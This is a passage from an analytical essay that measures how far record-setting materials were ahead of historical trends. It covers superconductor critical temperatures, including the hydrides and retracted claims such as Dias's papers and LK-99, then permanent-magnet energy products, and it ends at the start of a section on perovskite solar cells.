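YBCO's lead also depends on which materials are counted. AI Impacts' series leaves out the strontium compound of December 1986. Including it raises the previous record from 35 K to 40 K and cuts YBCO's lead from 140 years to about 110. Also including materials under pressure raises the previous record to 52 K and cuts the lead to just over 60 years.

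The 35 K figure for the lanthanum compound is the temperature at which its resistance began to fall. The January 1986 samples would not have set a record if records required zero resistance. Even the Tokyo group's purer material, in December, had zero resistance only up to 23 K, about the same as the old record. In purified YBCO, by contrast, the transition to zero resistance was complete at 92 K.

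### Why the famous discovery is not the largest jump

Accounts of high-temperature superconductivity usually begin with the 1986 paper by Bednorz and Müller, who won the 1987 Nobel Prize in Physics. Their material was only 26 years ahead of a straight-line trend, because it beat the old record by 12 K and the formula subtracts the 13 years in which the record had not changed. They had found a new family of materials, and the first member discovered is rarely the best. YBCO then raised the record by another 58 K in a single year.

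One can also treat the cuprates as one discovery and compare YBCO directly with the trend up to 1973. By this measure YBCO was about 214 years ahead, since that trend would not have reached 93 K until around 2200. AI Impacts' figure is lower because its rate of 0.41 K a year already includes the 1986 jump.

The 1986 paper also drew many more researchers into the search. At the end of 1987 a physicist in industry told the *Wall Street Journal* that people had spent more hours on cuprates that year than on all superconductors in the previous 75 years. The extra effort may explain some of the progress in 1988. It is a weaker explanation for YBCO, which Wu and Chu found less than two months after the Boston conference, before most of the newcomers had started.

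Outside the cuprates, progress in raising Tc stayed close to the 1911–1973 trend line. Maple's *High Temperature Superconductivity* (1998) mentions two other materials with a Tc of about 30 K, and the trend line gives 31 K for that year. So the plateau after 1973 would probably have ended even without Müller and Bednorz. *Electron-Phonon Superconductivity*, a 2001 review, also argues that other materials would have broken the 23 K record many times by then.

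The record temperature also rose faster after the jump than before it. AI Impacts estimates that it rose by 0.41 K a year before YBCO and 5.7 K a year afterwards. The second figure depends on the period chosen. From 1986 to 1993 the record rose by 14 K a year, but counting from early 1987, which excludes YBCO's own jump, it rose by about 6.5 K a year, and most of that rise came in early 1988.

### From a high Tc to a useful wire

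In March 1987 Bertram Batlogg of Bell Laboratories told AIP's reporter, "We will be living in a different world ten years from now." His laboratory had just found that YBCO in liquid nitrogen could carry 1,100 amperes per square centimetre. The result was welcome because some experts had begun to fear that the new materials could carry hardly any current, but it was far below what magnets and power cables need. Wires of the older niobium compounds, cooled with helium, carried up to 500,000 amperes per square centimetre.

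A material stops superconducting when the current through it exceeds a limit called the critical current. YBCO's critical current was at first no higher than that of earlier superconductors. A high Tc had never been enough to make a material useful. The magnets in Fermilab's particle accelerator used an older alloy at 4.6 K, even though niobium-germanium had been known to superconduct at 23 K since 1973.

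The main problem was that the ceramic consisted of many small crystal grains pointing in different directions, and current passes poorly between misaligned grains. Maple reports about a million amperes per square centimetre in thin films grown on a single crystal, but only 1,000 to 10,000 in ordinary bulk ceramic, where a magnetic field reduced the current further. Partly melting YBCO and letting it solidify in an orderly way raised the bulk figure to about 100,000. A cable needs its grains aligned along its whole length, but the material is brittle and manufacturers can't draw it into wire like a metal.

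Two kinds of wire came out of this work. In the bismuth compounds, the layers slide over each other much as they do in graphite, so manufacturers could line up the grains by rolling. Bismuth wires became the first generation of cuprate wire, but they carry less current because magnetic fields move through them too easily. The second kind is a thin, aligned film of YBCO deposited on a flexible tape. By 1998 such films, cooled to 64 K with nitrogen under reduced pressure, carried more current in strong magnetic fields than the niobium materials did in liquid helium.

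In 2015, Chu and colleagues still considered YBCO and its close relatives the best cuprates for applications, although the bismuth, thallium and mercury compounds all have a higher Tc. YBCO is sturdier and performs better in strong magnetic fields. By then, manufacturers had learned to make long lengths of cuprate tape. In *The Search for Higher Tc in Houston* (2017), Chu describes kilometre-long ribbons and prototype devices that outperformed their conventional equivalents, but writes that there were still no commercially viable devices thirty years after YBCO.

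## Superconducting records after 1993 and the claims that were withdrawn

The mercury compound of 1993, known as Hg1223, superconducts at 133 K at ambient pressure, a record that stood for 33 years. By 1994, physicists had raised its Tc to 164 K by squeezing it between diamonds at 31 gigapascals (GPa), or about 300,000 atmospheres. Records have since been kept separately for ambient pressure, where the highest Tc is 151 K, and for any pressure, where it is 298 K (25 °C), in a sample about a hundredth of a millimetre across. Only the ambient-pressure records are useful for building cables, but the any-pressure records are the natural measure of how warm a superconductor can get.

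### The ambient record and pressure quenching

Pressure raises the Tc of Hg1223, but the gain normally disappears when the pressure is released. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, kept most of the gain by suddenly releasing the pressure while the sample was very cold. Diamond makers use a similar technique, according to Schafler, in *University of Houston Physicists Break Superconductivity Temperature Record*. Diamond forms under pressure and remains diamond after the pressure is released because its atoms can't easily rearrange into graphite.

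The Houston group first compressed each crystal in a diamond anvil cell, a small press that squeezes a sample between the tips of two diamonds, and measured its Tc there. They then cooled the cell, usually to 4.2 K, and released its screws. Finally they warmed the crystal at ambient pressure and recorded the Tc it had kept:

| Pressure before release | Temperature at release | Tc under pressure | Tc after release |
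|---|---|---|---|
| 26.0 GPa | 77 K | 152 K | 139 K |
| 28.4 GPa | 4.2 K | 154 K | 147 K |
| 10.1 GPa | 4.2 K | 152 K | 147 K |
| 10.9 GPa | 4.2 K | 154 K | 149 K |
| 18.9 GPa | 4.2 K | 158 K | 151 K |

The temperature at release mattered more than the pressure. The first two rows show results for the same crystal, which kept a Tc 8 K higher when the group released the pressure at the lower temperature. X-rays showed the original crystal structure with blurred diffraction lines, so the researchers think strain and defects preserve the high-Tc state. In a sixth run, the resistance dropped at 172 K on warming, but the drop was gone when they cooled the crystal again, and they have not been able to reproduce it.

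The crystals are thin squares, 80 to 120 microns from corner to corner. Dumé (2026), in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*, gives their size as 50 to 80 microns, which is roughly the length of a side. One crystal kept its raised Tc for at least three days at 77 K, with a slight decline. Heating above 200 K degrades the effect, and one crystal's Tc fell from 147 K to 143 K after the group warmed it to room temperature.

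A few degrees of the gain may come from the way the group measured it. The untreated crystals began to expel a magnetic field at 133 K, whereas the 151 K figure for the quenched crystals marks where their resistance began to fall. When measured by resistance, an untreated crystal had a Tc of 137 K under only 0.5 GPa. The group also took one quenched crystal out of the cell for a magnetic test. About 78 per cent of its volume superconducted, but only below about 140 K, perhaps because it had warmed up during the transfer.

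Even at 151 K, the new record is late. The ambient record rose by 1.57 K a year from 1911 to 1993, and at that pace it would have passed 151 K in 2004 and reached 185 K by 2026:

Quenched Hg1223: (151 − 133) / 1.57 − 33 ≈ −22 years

A new record in 2026 would have had to reach about 200 K to count as a discontinuity. But most of the slope of the trend behind that threshold comes from the cuprates' jump in the late 1980s. The record has risen 0.55 K a year since 1993, still faster than the 0.31 K a year from 1911 to 1973.

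### How hydrides work

Hydrides, which are compounds of hydrogen with other elements, hold the record for the highest Tc when any pressure is allowed. In the BCS formula, faster atomic vibrations raise Tc, and hydrogen, the lightest atom, vibrates fastest. In 1968 the physicist Neil Ashcroft proposed that hydrogen squeezed into a metal might superconduct at high temperatures, but experimenters still have no direct evidence of metallic hydrogen. In 2004 he suggested hydrogen-rich compounds instead. The other atoms in these compounds supply part of the compression, an effect that *Superconductivity of Tellurium Polyhydride with Tc above 90K* (2026) calls "pre-compression".

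In many of the best hydrides, hydrogen atoms form a cage around each metal atom. The metal gives up electrons, which enter states that weaken the bonds between neighbouring hydrogen atoms, so the hydrogen forms a conducting network instead of separate molecules. This network has many electrons available for pairing, and they interact strongly with the fast vibrations of the hydrogen. The older metals could not combine these properties without becoming unstable, but in the hydrides extreme pressure holds the crystal together.

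Theorists usually predicted these compounds before anyone made them. Their programs search for the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy at a given pressure, then calculate its vibrations and its Tc. Calculations published in 2014 pointed to sulfur hydrides, and in 2015 Mikhail Eremets's group in Mainz measured a Tc of 203 K in H3S at about 150 GPa. *Isotropic Superconductivity in Room-temperature Superconductor LaSc2H24* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two more cases. Theorists predicted the calcium hydride CaH6 in 2012, and two teams made it a decade later. They predicted the lanthanum hydride LaH10 in 2017, and two groups had confirmed it by 2019. Someone who followed these calculations would have had good reason to expect the hydrides, whereas the theory of the early 1980s gave little reason to expect the cuprates.

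### The evidence for 298 K

Yanming Ma's group at Jilin University in China predicted in 2024 that adding scandium to lanthanum hydride would produce LaSc2H24, with a Tc of up to 316 K. In October 2025 Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) reported making this compound in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*. They placed a speck of lanthanum-scandium alloy between layers of ammonia borane, a solid source of hydrogen, and heated it with a laser at about 260 GPa. Earlier attempts at lower pressures had reached at most about 250 K. A member of the group told Dumé (2025), in *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures*, that most of the experiments failed and that the group damaged at least 70 pairs of diamonds.

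Song and colleagues report thirteen reproducible runs. In the four cells they present as representative, resistance began to fall between 283 and 298 K, and in two of these it reached zero within the noise. The physicist Jorge Hirsch, a critic of hydride research, had warned that a short circuit can imitate zero resistance, so the group checked that all four electrodes still conducted. They also tested their equipment on LaH10 and measured a transition temperature of 248 K, close to the accepted value.

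Magnetic fields break up electron pairs, so they should lower a superconductor's Tc. In one cell, a field of 9 tesla lowered Tc from 296 to 285 K, and three other cells showed the same effect. The group did not test directly whether the material expels a magnetic field, because a sample 10 to 20 microns wide gives too weak a signal. Other physicists have detected this expulsion in a cerium hydride at up to about 140 GPa with sensors embedded in the diamond, but the method has not yet worked above 200 GPa.

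The compound's identity is less certain than the superconductivity. X-rays revealed the positions of the metal atoms but not of the hydrogen, so the group estimated the hydrogen content from the volume of the crystal. Sven Friedemann, a physicist at the University of Bristol who was not part of the team, told Dumé that the resistance and field measurements strongly suggest superconductivity, but he was less sure that LaSc2H24 was the structure responsible.

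Doubts about superconductivity in hydrides as a class have weakened. Rini's *Superconductivity Experts Speak Up for Hydride Research* describes an independent analysis of disputed data, which concluded that the effect is likely genuine. Physicists have since added evidence from trapped magnetic fields and electron tunnelling, according to a German Physical Society conference abstract (DPG, 2026).

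### The any-pressure record against its trend

Up to 2015 the any-pressure record had risen by an average of 1.91 K a year, and up to 2019 by 2.28 K a year. Measured against those rates, two hydrides count as discontinuities:

LaH10: (250 − 203) / 1.91 − 4 ≈ 21 years

LaSc2H24: (298 − 250) / 2.28 − 6 ≈ 15 years

The table shows how many years ahead of the trend each record came, assuming either straight-line or steady percentage growth since 1911. Negative numbers mean the record came late.

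| Record | Year | Tc | Pressure | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3S | 2015 | 203 K | about 150 GPa | −1 | −16 |
| LaH10 | 2019 | 250 K | about 170 GPa | 21 | 2 |
| LaSc2H24 | 2025 | 298 K | about 260 GPa | 15 | −1 |
| Quenched Hg1223 | 2026 | 151 K | ambient | −22 | −30 |

H3S opened up the field but was not ahead of trend, because its 39 K gain only made up for 21 years without a record. How far the other two hydrides were ahead depends on the shape of the trend. The record was flattening up to 1973, so a straight line suited it. The record at any pressure now curves upward, having risen by 0.31 K a year before 1973 and 5.3 K a year since, so AI Impacts' usual rule would favour an exponential trend. On that trend, no record since 1993 is a discontinuity.

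The figure for LaSc2H24 is also sensitive to small changes in the data. A rival group led by Russell Hemley had reported 260 K in lanthanum hydride, and if that counts as the previous record, the lead falls from 15 years to 10. Friedemann gives 295 K for the new compound instead of 298 K. With both changes, the lead is just under nine years, even on the straight line.

### Did progress speed up after 1987?

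AI Impacts estimated a rate of 5.7 K a year for the period after YBCO. If the ambient-pressure record had kept rising at that rate from 133 K in 1993, it would have passed 300 K in 2022 and reached 321 K in 2026. The actual record is less than half of that 2026 figure, so the fast progress at ambient pressure ended within a few years.

The estimate holds up much better if we count records set at any pressure. From YBCO in 1987 to LaSc2H24 in 2025, the record rose by an average of 5.4 K a year, although none of that rise came between 1994 and 2015. The later rise came from a different family of materials, which theorists found by calculation and which has a different pairing mechanism, so it's hard to see it as a continuation of the earlier one. Because the average combines two separate discoveries, it is a poor guide to how fast the record will rise next.

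No hydride has yet raised the ambient-pressure record. *Superconductivity in MgHCu3 perovskite revisited* (2026) rules out any immediate use for hydrides, since only diamond anvils can reach the necessary pressures and the samples are at most a few dozen microns wide. Lower pressures have so far meant a much lower Tc. LaBeH8 has a Tc of 110 K at 80 GPa. *Superconducting Hydride Mg2RhH6 Experimentally Achieved at Lower Pressure* (2026) reports a compound that superconducts at 30 GPa, but with a Tc of 24 K, about the same as the 1973 record for metals.

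The nickelates (nickel oxides), another family of superconductors, have improved quickly but have not set an overall record. In 2023 physicists found signs of superconductivity near 80 K in a nickelate under pressure. *镍氧化物超导转变温度突破100 K* (Zhu, 2026) reports that a Chinese team raised the family's record to 100.5 K in August 2026. That figure comes from a radio-frequency test. In resistance measurements, the same material begins to superconduct at 93 K. At ambient pressure, the best nickelate films begin to superconduct above 60 K, according to a paper cited in *Enhanced and robust superconductivity in La0.8Sr0.2NiO2 membranes compressed up to 210 GPa* (2026).

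Superconducting temperatures in cuprates under pressure are also rising again. *Evidence for superconductivity at 190 K in a pressure-overdoped cuprate* (2026) reports a bismuth compound that, at 60 GPa, exceeds the old cuprate record by 26 K. Magnetic susceptibility was measured directly only up to 39 GPa, so the evidence for the highest value comes from reflected radio signals.

Machine learning may lead physicists to test more candidates and so set more records. Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* (2026) announced two superconductors that physicists discovered with the help of machine learning.

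### Records that were withdrawn

In October 2020, a group led by Ranga Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester, reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen superconducted at 288 K under about 260 GPa. Other physicists soon treated the result as valid. *LaBH8* (2021) called it the culmination of the hydride rush, and *Prediction of high-Tc superconductivity in ternary lanthanum borohydrides* (2021) listed it among established results.

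The weakness was in the data processing. A tiny sample gives a faint magnetic signal on top of a much larger one from the apparatus, so researchers subtract the background. Dias's group did this with a non-standard procedure that their paper did not properly explain. *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022, although all nine authors disagreed (Banks, 2023, *Superconductivity ‘damaged’ as researchers look to move on from retractions*).

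In March 2023 Dias's group reported superconductivity at 294 K and only 1 GPa in lutetium hydride with added nitrogen. Other laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and theorists could find no compound of the three elements that would explain it. Hemley's group found signs of superconductivity at up to 276 K, but in samples that Dias's group had supplied. Eight of the paper's eleven authors asked *Nature* to retract it, partly because it misrepresented where the materials came from and how the data had been processed, as Conover and Riordon (2023) report. *Nature* retracted the paper on 7 November. Rochester's early inquiries had found no evidence of misconduct, but in 2024 investigators appointed by the university concluded that Dias had committed misconduct.

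A third paper from Dias's group, from 2021, had reported superconductivity in an yttrium hydride at 262 K, slightly above the temperature reported for lanthanum hydride. *Physical Review Letters* retracted it too, after most of the co-authors questioned the origin of data that Dias alone had provided and the journal could not obtain the raw data. Dias stood by the data. Other papers had cited the retracted paper 178 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Superconductor researcher loses fifth paper*.

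The claim that LK-99 is a superconductor seems to have been an honest mistake. In July 2023 a South Korean team reported that this compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen superconducted at room temperature and ambient pressure. Laboratories around the world tried to make it. A group at Charles University in Prague shared its attempts in real time and could not reproduce the result, one of its members told Physics World. The samples contained copper sulfide, which changes crystal structure a little above 100 °C. Its resistance falls steeply as it cools through that change, which in an impure sample can look like the onset of superconductivity.

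A false record can distort the series twice, first by adding a false jump and then by making the next record look smaller. The 288 K claim would have been 16 years ahead of the straight-line trend in 2020. If it had stayed in the series, LaSc2H24 would have beaten it by only 10 K after five years, and would have been a year behind the trend instead of 15 years ahead. The claims near ambient pressure would have been larger jumps still. The lutetium compound would have been more than 70 years ahead of the ambient trend, and so would LK-99, even with a Tc of only 300 K. A search for discontinuities that looks for the biggest jumps will therefore tend to find errors as well.

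### When a record should count

A reasonable rule is to count a record once a second laboratory has made its own sample and found a similar Tc, and to date it from the first report. A new sample is needed because tests on borrowed material, like Hemley's on the lutetium compound, can repeat a fault in the original. Both laboratories should see resistance fall to zero and at least one magnetic sign of superconductivity, because requiring only a drop in resistance would have admitted LK-99.

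YBCO passed such a test within days. LaH10 took longer, and checking it changed the reported temperature. Hemley's group first saw resistance drop at 280 K, but Eremets was not convinced, according to Scientific American's *First Hint of Near-Room-Temperature Superconductor Tantalizes Physicists*. Eremets's own early result was 215 K, as Physics Today's *pressurized superconductors approach room temperature realm* reported. In 2019 Hemley's group published 260 K and Eremets's group published 250 K. The Jilin group later reported 248 K, which is one reason to prefer the lower figure in the calculation above.

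No outside laboratory appears to have published a reproduction of either of the newest records, 151 K and 298 K. Another group has reported a drop in resistance at 274 K in a lanthanum-scandium hydride with a different structure, which makes the 298 K result more plausible but doesn't confirm it. In July 2026, nine months after the 298 K report, the MgHCu3 paper still gave 250–260 K as the highest reliably confirmed Tc. Under the rule, the ambient-pressure record remains 133 K and the record at any pressure remains 250 K or 260 K.

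The rule takes longer to apply when experiments are this hard. Few laboratories can work at 260 GPa, so a year without a reproduction is only weak evidence against the LaSc2H24 claim. The Houston experiment needs much lower pressures, so a failure to reproduce it over the next few years would be stronger evidence against it.

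## Permanent magnets from steel to neodymium-iron-boron

Permanent magnets, like superconductors, improved through the discovery of new materials, but their record energy density rose far more smoothly. The best magnets now store about sixty times as much energy per unit volume as the steel magnets of 1917. Five families of materials set the records, and some of them began with an accident or a mistaken theory.

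### The energy product and its ceiling

The atoms in a magnet act as tiny magnets that point the same way, and magnetisation, M, is their combined strength per unit volume. A magnet creates a field inside itself that opposes its own magnetisation. Coercivity is the reverse field needed to reduce the magnetisation to zero, so a magnet with low coercivity can demagnetise itself.

The opposing field depends on the magnet's shape. It is close to zero along a thin needle and as large as the magnetisation across a flat plate. *Applying Permanent Magnets* (Coey, 1996) gives the example of a steel with a magnetisation of 1,000 kiloamperes per metre (kA/m) and a coercivity of only 10 kA/m. A bar of this steel stays magnetised only if it is about 15 times as long as it is thick, which is why old magnets were long bars, sometimes bent into horseshoes.

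To compare magnets, engineers magnetise a sample fully, apply a growing reverse field H, and plot the flux density B until it falls to zero. The largest product of B and the size of H along this demagnetisation curve is the maximum energy product, (BH)max, measured in kilojoules per cubic metre (kJ/m³). It is twice the energy per unit of magnet volume that a magnet of the best shape stores in the field around it. A magnet with double the energy product can therefore do the same job with half the volume.

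The energy product has a ceiling, which Coey (2020), in *Perspective and Prospects for Rare Earth Permanent Magnets*, derives from the shape effect. With no outside field, the field and flux density inside the magnet are

H = −N·M and B = μ0(H + M) = μ0(1 − N)·M

where μ0 is the magnetic constant and N runs from 0 for a needle to 1 for a plate. The product is therefore

|B·H| = μ0·N(1 − N)·M²

Since N(1 − N) is largest at N = ½, where it equals ¼, the ceiling is μ0Ms²/4. Ms is the saturation magnetisation, which a material reaches when all its atomic magnets line up. The best shape is a block twice as wide as it is high, according to *Micromagnetics of rare-earth efficient permanent magnets* (2019). In Nd2Fe14B, the compound behind neodymium magnets, μ0Ms is 1.61 tesla:

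1.61² / (4 × 4π × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 516,000 J/m³, or 516 kJ/m³

A magnet can approach this ceiling only if its coercivity is at least half its magnetisation. Below that, low coercivity limits the energy product.

### From steel to neodymium

Most values in the table come from Liu, in *Sm–Co high-temperature permanent magnet materials*. The steel figure comes from *Ab Initio Magnetic Properties of Rare-Earth Lean Nd-based Hard Magnets* (2023), and the neodymium magnet figures come from Kyodo News PR Wire, *Toward high energy product Nd-Fe-B magnets*, and *Database of novel magnetic materials for high-performance permanent magnet development* (2019).

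| Magnet | Year | (BH)max, kJ/m³ | What resists demagnetisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet steel | about 1917 | 8 | defects in the metal |
| Alnico 5 | 1940s | 40 | needle-shaped particles |
| Hard ferrite | about 1950 | 12–28 | crystal structure |
| Improved alnico | 1960s | 103 | needle-shaped particles |
| SmCo5 | 1968 | 147 | crystal structure |
| SmCo5 | 1970 | 159 | crystal structure |
| Sm2Co17 type | 1977 | 240 | crystal structure and internal cell walls |
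| Nd-Fe-B | 1983 | 320 | crystal structure |
| Nd-Fe-B | by 1993 | 416 | crystal structure |
| Nd-Fe-B | by 2019 | 470 | crystal structure |

Ordinary iron loses its magnetisation easily because a small region can reverse first, and its boundary, called a domain wall, then sweeps through the metal. Carbon, tungsten and chromium made steel harder to demagnetise by creating defects that hold these walls in place. In 1917, the Japanese physicist Kotaro Honda introduced a stronger magnet steel containing cobalt.

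Alnico, an alloy of aluminium, nickel, cobalt and iron, goes back to an accident in 1932. Tokushichi Mishima was studying an iron-nickel alloy with added aluminium when shavings from a sample clung to it, as Kozawa recounts in *Trends and Problems in Research of Permanent Magnets for Motors*. The new alloy had two to three times the coercivity of Honda's steel. Heat treatment makes alnico separate into tiny iron-cobalt needles within a nonmagnetic metal. The magnetisation lies most easily along the length of each needle, so the needles' shape makes it hard to reverse.

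In the later families, the crystal has a preferred direction of magnetisation, a property called magnetocrystalline anisotropy. Ferrites, which are ceramics made mostly of iron oxide, get it from the arrangement of oxygen around some of their iron atoms. Rare-earth magnets get it from samarium, whose magnetic electrons form an elongated cloud, or neodymium, whose cloud is flattened. Givord (1987), in *Rare Earth-Transition Metal Permanent Magnets*, explains that the electric charges of neighbouring atoms hold this cloud, and the magnetisation with it, in one direction. Pure rare earths lose their ferromagnetism before they warm to room temperature, so these magnets also need cobalt or iron.

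Sm2Co17 has a higher magnetisation than SmCo5, but the methods that worked for SmCo5 gave it very little coercivity. Adding copper raised the coercivity, and in 1977 a group at the Japanese company TDK also added zirconium and more iron. After a long heat treatment, the alloy contains a network of cell walls that pin the domain walls.

The next family of magnets followed a shortage of cobalt, most of which came from Zaire. The price of cobalt rose sixfold in the two years to 1979, and researchers looked for a magnet based on iron. Masato Sagawa of Sumitomo Special Metals thought that the iron atoms in earlier rare-earth compounds were too close together, and added boron to push them apart. The result was the strongest magnet in the world, but Kozawa reports that the spacing had hardly changed. The boron had improved the iron's magnetism chemically. General Motors researchers found the same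 compound while using boron to help their alloys solidify without a crystal structure.

### Did magnets double in strength every twelve years?

Coey (2011) states in *Hard Magnetic Materials* that the energy product doubled roughly every 12 years over much of the twentieth century. The table supports this for 1917 to 1983, when the energy product rose from 8 to 320 kJ/m³. That is a little over five doublings in 66 years, or one every 12.4 years. Starting from the 6 kJ/m³ that some sources give for cobalt steel, it is one every 11.5 years.

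*The Seven Magnetic Moments*, a web page from Coey's university, Trinity College Dublin, applies the claim to the whole century. A doubling every 12 years for a century would be a 320-fold improvement, but the page describes modern magnets as more than a hundred times as powerful as those of Einstein's childhood. A hundredfold gain over a century is one doubling every 15 years. The page also gives a record energy product of 540 kJ/m³, which can't be right because it exceeds the theoretical maximum for a neodymium magnet.

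Growth slowed soon after 1983. The record rose from 320 to 416 kJ/m³ by 1993, a pace at which it would double in 26 years, and has risen by only 13 per cent since. If it had kept doubling every 12 years, it would now be about 3,800 kJ/m³. Even iron-cobalt, an exceptionally magnetic alloy, has a ceiling of about 1,190 kJ/m³, according to *Optimizing α''-Fe16N2 as permanent magnet via alloying* (2025). The record has not yet doubled since 1996, when Coey forecast an S-shaped curve with one more doubling possible but not a second.

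### Were SmCo5 and Nd-Fe-B ahead of trend?

Liu dates the best alnico only to the 1960s. If we take 1960, the record had been rising by 2.21 kJ/m³ a year before SmCo5, and by 1977 the average since 1917 was 3.87 a year. On a straight-line trend the leads are

SmCo5: (147 − 103) / 2.21 − 8 ≈ 12 years

Nd-Fe-B: (320 − 240) / 3.87 − 6 ≈ 15 years

On an exponential trend, the prior rates are 5.9 and 5.7 per cent a year in logarithms:

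SmCo5: ln(147/103) / 0.0594 − 8 ≈ −2 years

Nd-Fe-B: ln(320/240) / 0.0567 − 6 ≈ −1 year

Both magnets therefore count as discontinuities relative to a linear trend, though they arrived slightly later than an exponential trend predicted. The exponential trend is the better choice because the record's average growth increased from 2.2 kJ/m³ a year before 1960 to about 8 kJ/m³ a year between 1960 and 1977.

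The straight-line leads are also sensitive to the dates and values used. *Permanent magnets including undulators and wigglers* (2011) dates two improved grades of alnico to 1956. If one of them had already reached 103 kJ/m³, the lead of SmCo5 would fall to six years, whereas dating that value to 1965 would raise the lead to 19 years. The lead of Nd-Fe-B would be only seven years if the first magnets had reached 290 kJ/m³ instead of 320. It would be about 11 years if a refined samarium-cobalt magnet of 263 kJ/m³, which Liu mentions without a date, had appeared in 1980. Neither SmCo5 nor Nd-Fe-B was clearly ahead of trend, whereas the cuprate YBCO was decades ahead even of an exponential trend.

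### How separate discoveries made a smooth curve

Even a perfect magnet of SmCo5 or Nd-Fe-B would not have counted as a discontinuity, because neither material could reach an energy product ten years ahead of the exponential trend. That would have required 300 kJ/m³ for SmCo5 in 1968 and nearly 600 kJ/m³ for Nd-Fe-B in 1983. *Permanent magnet applications* (Coey, 2002) lists their maximum possible energy products as 219 and 516 kJ/m³.

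The theoretical maximum energy product rises by about half at each step from SmCo5 to Sm2Co17 (336 kJ/m³) to Nd2Fe14B.

A new family also tends to start well below the record. The discovery in 1966 that YCo5, a compound of yttrium and cobalt, has an extremely strong preferred direction of magnetization opened the way to rare-earth magnets. But the first YCo5 magnets had an energy product of only 8 kJ/m³, the same as steel in 1917, and a year later SmCo5 had just caught up with the alnico of the 1940s. The record series leaves out these early magnets, so when the new family first appears in it, it is only moderately better than the old one.

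The progress was also smooth partly because of the order of discovery, with samarium-cobalt magnets coming between alnico and neodymium magnets. If researchers had gone straight from alnico to a 320 kJ/m³ neodymium magnet in 1968, it would have been 11 years ahead of the exponential trend.

Growth in the energy product slowed because most of the earlier gains had come from higher coercivity. Alnico 5 and Nd-Fe-B keep almost the same magnetisation once the outside field is removed, equivalent to 1.28 and 1.35 tesla in Coey's 1996 figures, but their coercivities are 51 and 1,000 kA/m. Once coercivity is high enough for a magnet to keep its magnetisation in any shape, raising it further adds little to the energy product. Only higher magnetisation then raises the maximum possible energy product, and it also strengthens the demagnetising field.

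According to Coey's 2020 review, a material can make a magnet of any shape only if its anisotropy energy, the energy needed to turn the magnetisation away from its preferred direction, exceeds μ0Ms², which is four times the ceiling on its energy product. Iron-cobalt would need about 4.8 megajoules per cubic metre (MJ/m³). Nd2Fe14B has 4.9 MJ/m³, so such a value is possible, but ordinary iron-cobalt has a cubic crystal with no single preferred axis.

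### Cheap magnets that never set a record

Ferrites never appear in the record series because alnico was already stronger when they came into use, and they can reach only about 45 kJ/m³. Yet manufacturers now make about a million tonnes of ferrite magnets a year, seven times the weight of rare-earth magnets. Ferrites need no cobalt, and their coercivity is nearly five times that of alnico 5, so they can be made in almost any shape. Magnets made from an alloy of cobalt and platinum could be too, but platinum is too expensive for everyday use. According to Trinity College Dublin, an average family owned two magnets in the 1950s and now owns hundreds.

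Coey puts ferrites at about a tenth of the price of rare-earth magnets. Going by production figures in the same review, they store about a seventh as much energy per kilogram. If the price comparison is by weight, ferrites are only about 30 per cent cheaper per joule. But rare-earth magnets weren't on sale in the 1950s, when the alternative to ferrites was alnico. Measuring how far ferrites were ahead of trend on cost would require prices per joule from before and after their introduction, which the usual chart of energy products doesn't include.

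The energy-product record also understates how much of an advance Nd-Fe-B was. The first Nd-Fe-B magnets had an energy product only about a fifth higher than the 271 kJ/m³ that Liu gives for the best refined samarium-cobalt magnets. But Givord reported in 1987 that the basic alloy was nearly ten times cheaper, although making it into magnets was still expensive.

### The best magnets in 2026 and the search for substitutes

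In April 2026 SMM's *Zhong Ke San Huan Develops World's Highest Coercivity Ultra-High Performance NdFeB Magnet* reported a neodymium magnet with an energy product of 452 kJ/m³, measured by China's National Institute of Metrology. Magnets with an energy product of 470 kJ/m³ had been reported by 2019. State-of-the-art magnets in practical use have an energy product of around 350 kJ/m³, according to *Data-driven high-throughput search for the accelerated discovery of rare-earth-free permanent magnets* (2025). The new magnet's advance was in coercivity, which reached about 1,420 kA/m without heavy use of the rare earths dysprosium and terbium.

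Coercivity still matters because it falls as a magnet warms up, and magnets in car motors can reach 200 °C. Manufacturers add dysprosium to raise coercivity, but this lowers the magnetisation. Dysprosium is also a risky ingredient because its price can rise sharply, as it did from about $100 a kilogram in early 2009 to $3,400 in August 2011, according to McCallum, Lewis and colleagues' *Practical Aspects of Modern and Future Permanent Magnets* (2014). The Japanese company Proterial has developed a laboratory magnet without heavy rare earths that has a coercivity of at least 1,830 kA/m, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Proterial develops heavy rare earth free neo sintered magnet for EV motors*. Its remanence of 1.42 tesla limits its energy product to about 400 kJ/m³.

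Researchers are also looking for a rare-earth-free magnet to fill the wide gap between ferrites and neodymium magnets. Iron nitride, Fe16N2, contains only cheap elements and has a very high magnetisation, but its anisotropy is too weak for that magnetisation, so it tends to demagnetise itself. *Optimizing α''-Fe16N2 as permanent magnet via alloying* proposes adding small amounts of other metals to lower the magnetisation slightly while keeping most of the anisotropy.

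Many of the other promising figures come from calculations. The 2025 search for rare-earth-free magnets predicts 264 kJ/m³ for a zinc-iron compound, compared with 101 kJ/m³ for an existing manganese-aluminium alloy. But the compound's calculated anisotropy is 0.76 MJ/m³, and by Coey's rule it would need about 1.06 MJ/m³ to work as a magnet whatever its shape. Simulations in *Tailoring the material properties, nanostructure and grain alignment of Alnico magnets* (2026) give 135 kJ/m³ for one alnico design, about a third more than the best alnico of the 1960s.

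A solid magnet can also be weaker than laboratory results suggest. Researchers extrapolated an energy product of 350 kJ/m³ for a fully dense material made of aligned cobalt nanowires, but measured 65 kJ/m³ when they pressed nanowires into a dense block.

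## Perovskite solar cells and the record efficiency charts

The perovskites in solar cells are crystals that usually contain lead, iodine or bromine, and a small organic molecule. The efficiency of perovskite cells has risen faster than that of cells made from any earlier material, from 3.8 per cent in 2009 to 28.0 per cent in 2026. But a cell with perovskite as its only absorber has never held the efficiency record, even among single-absorber cells, because perovskites started so far behind the leaders.

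### How laboratories certify a record

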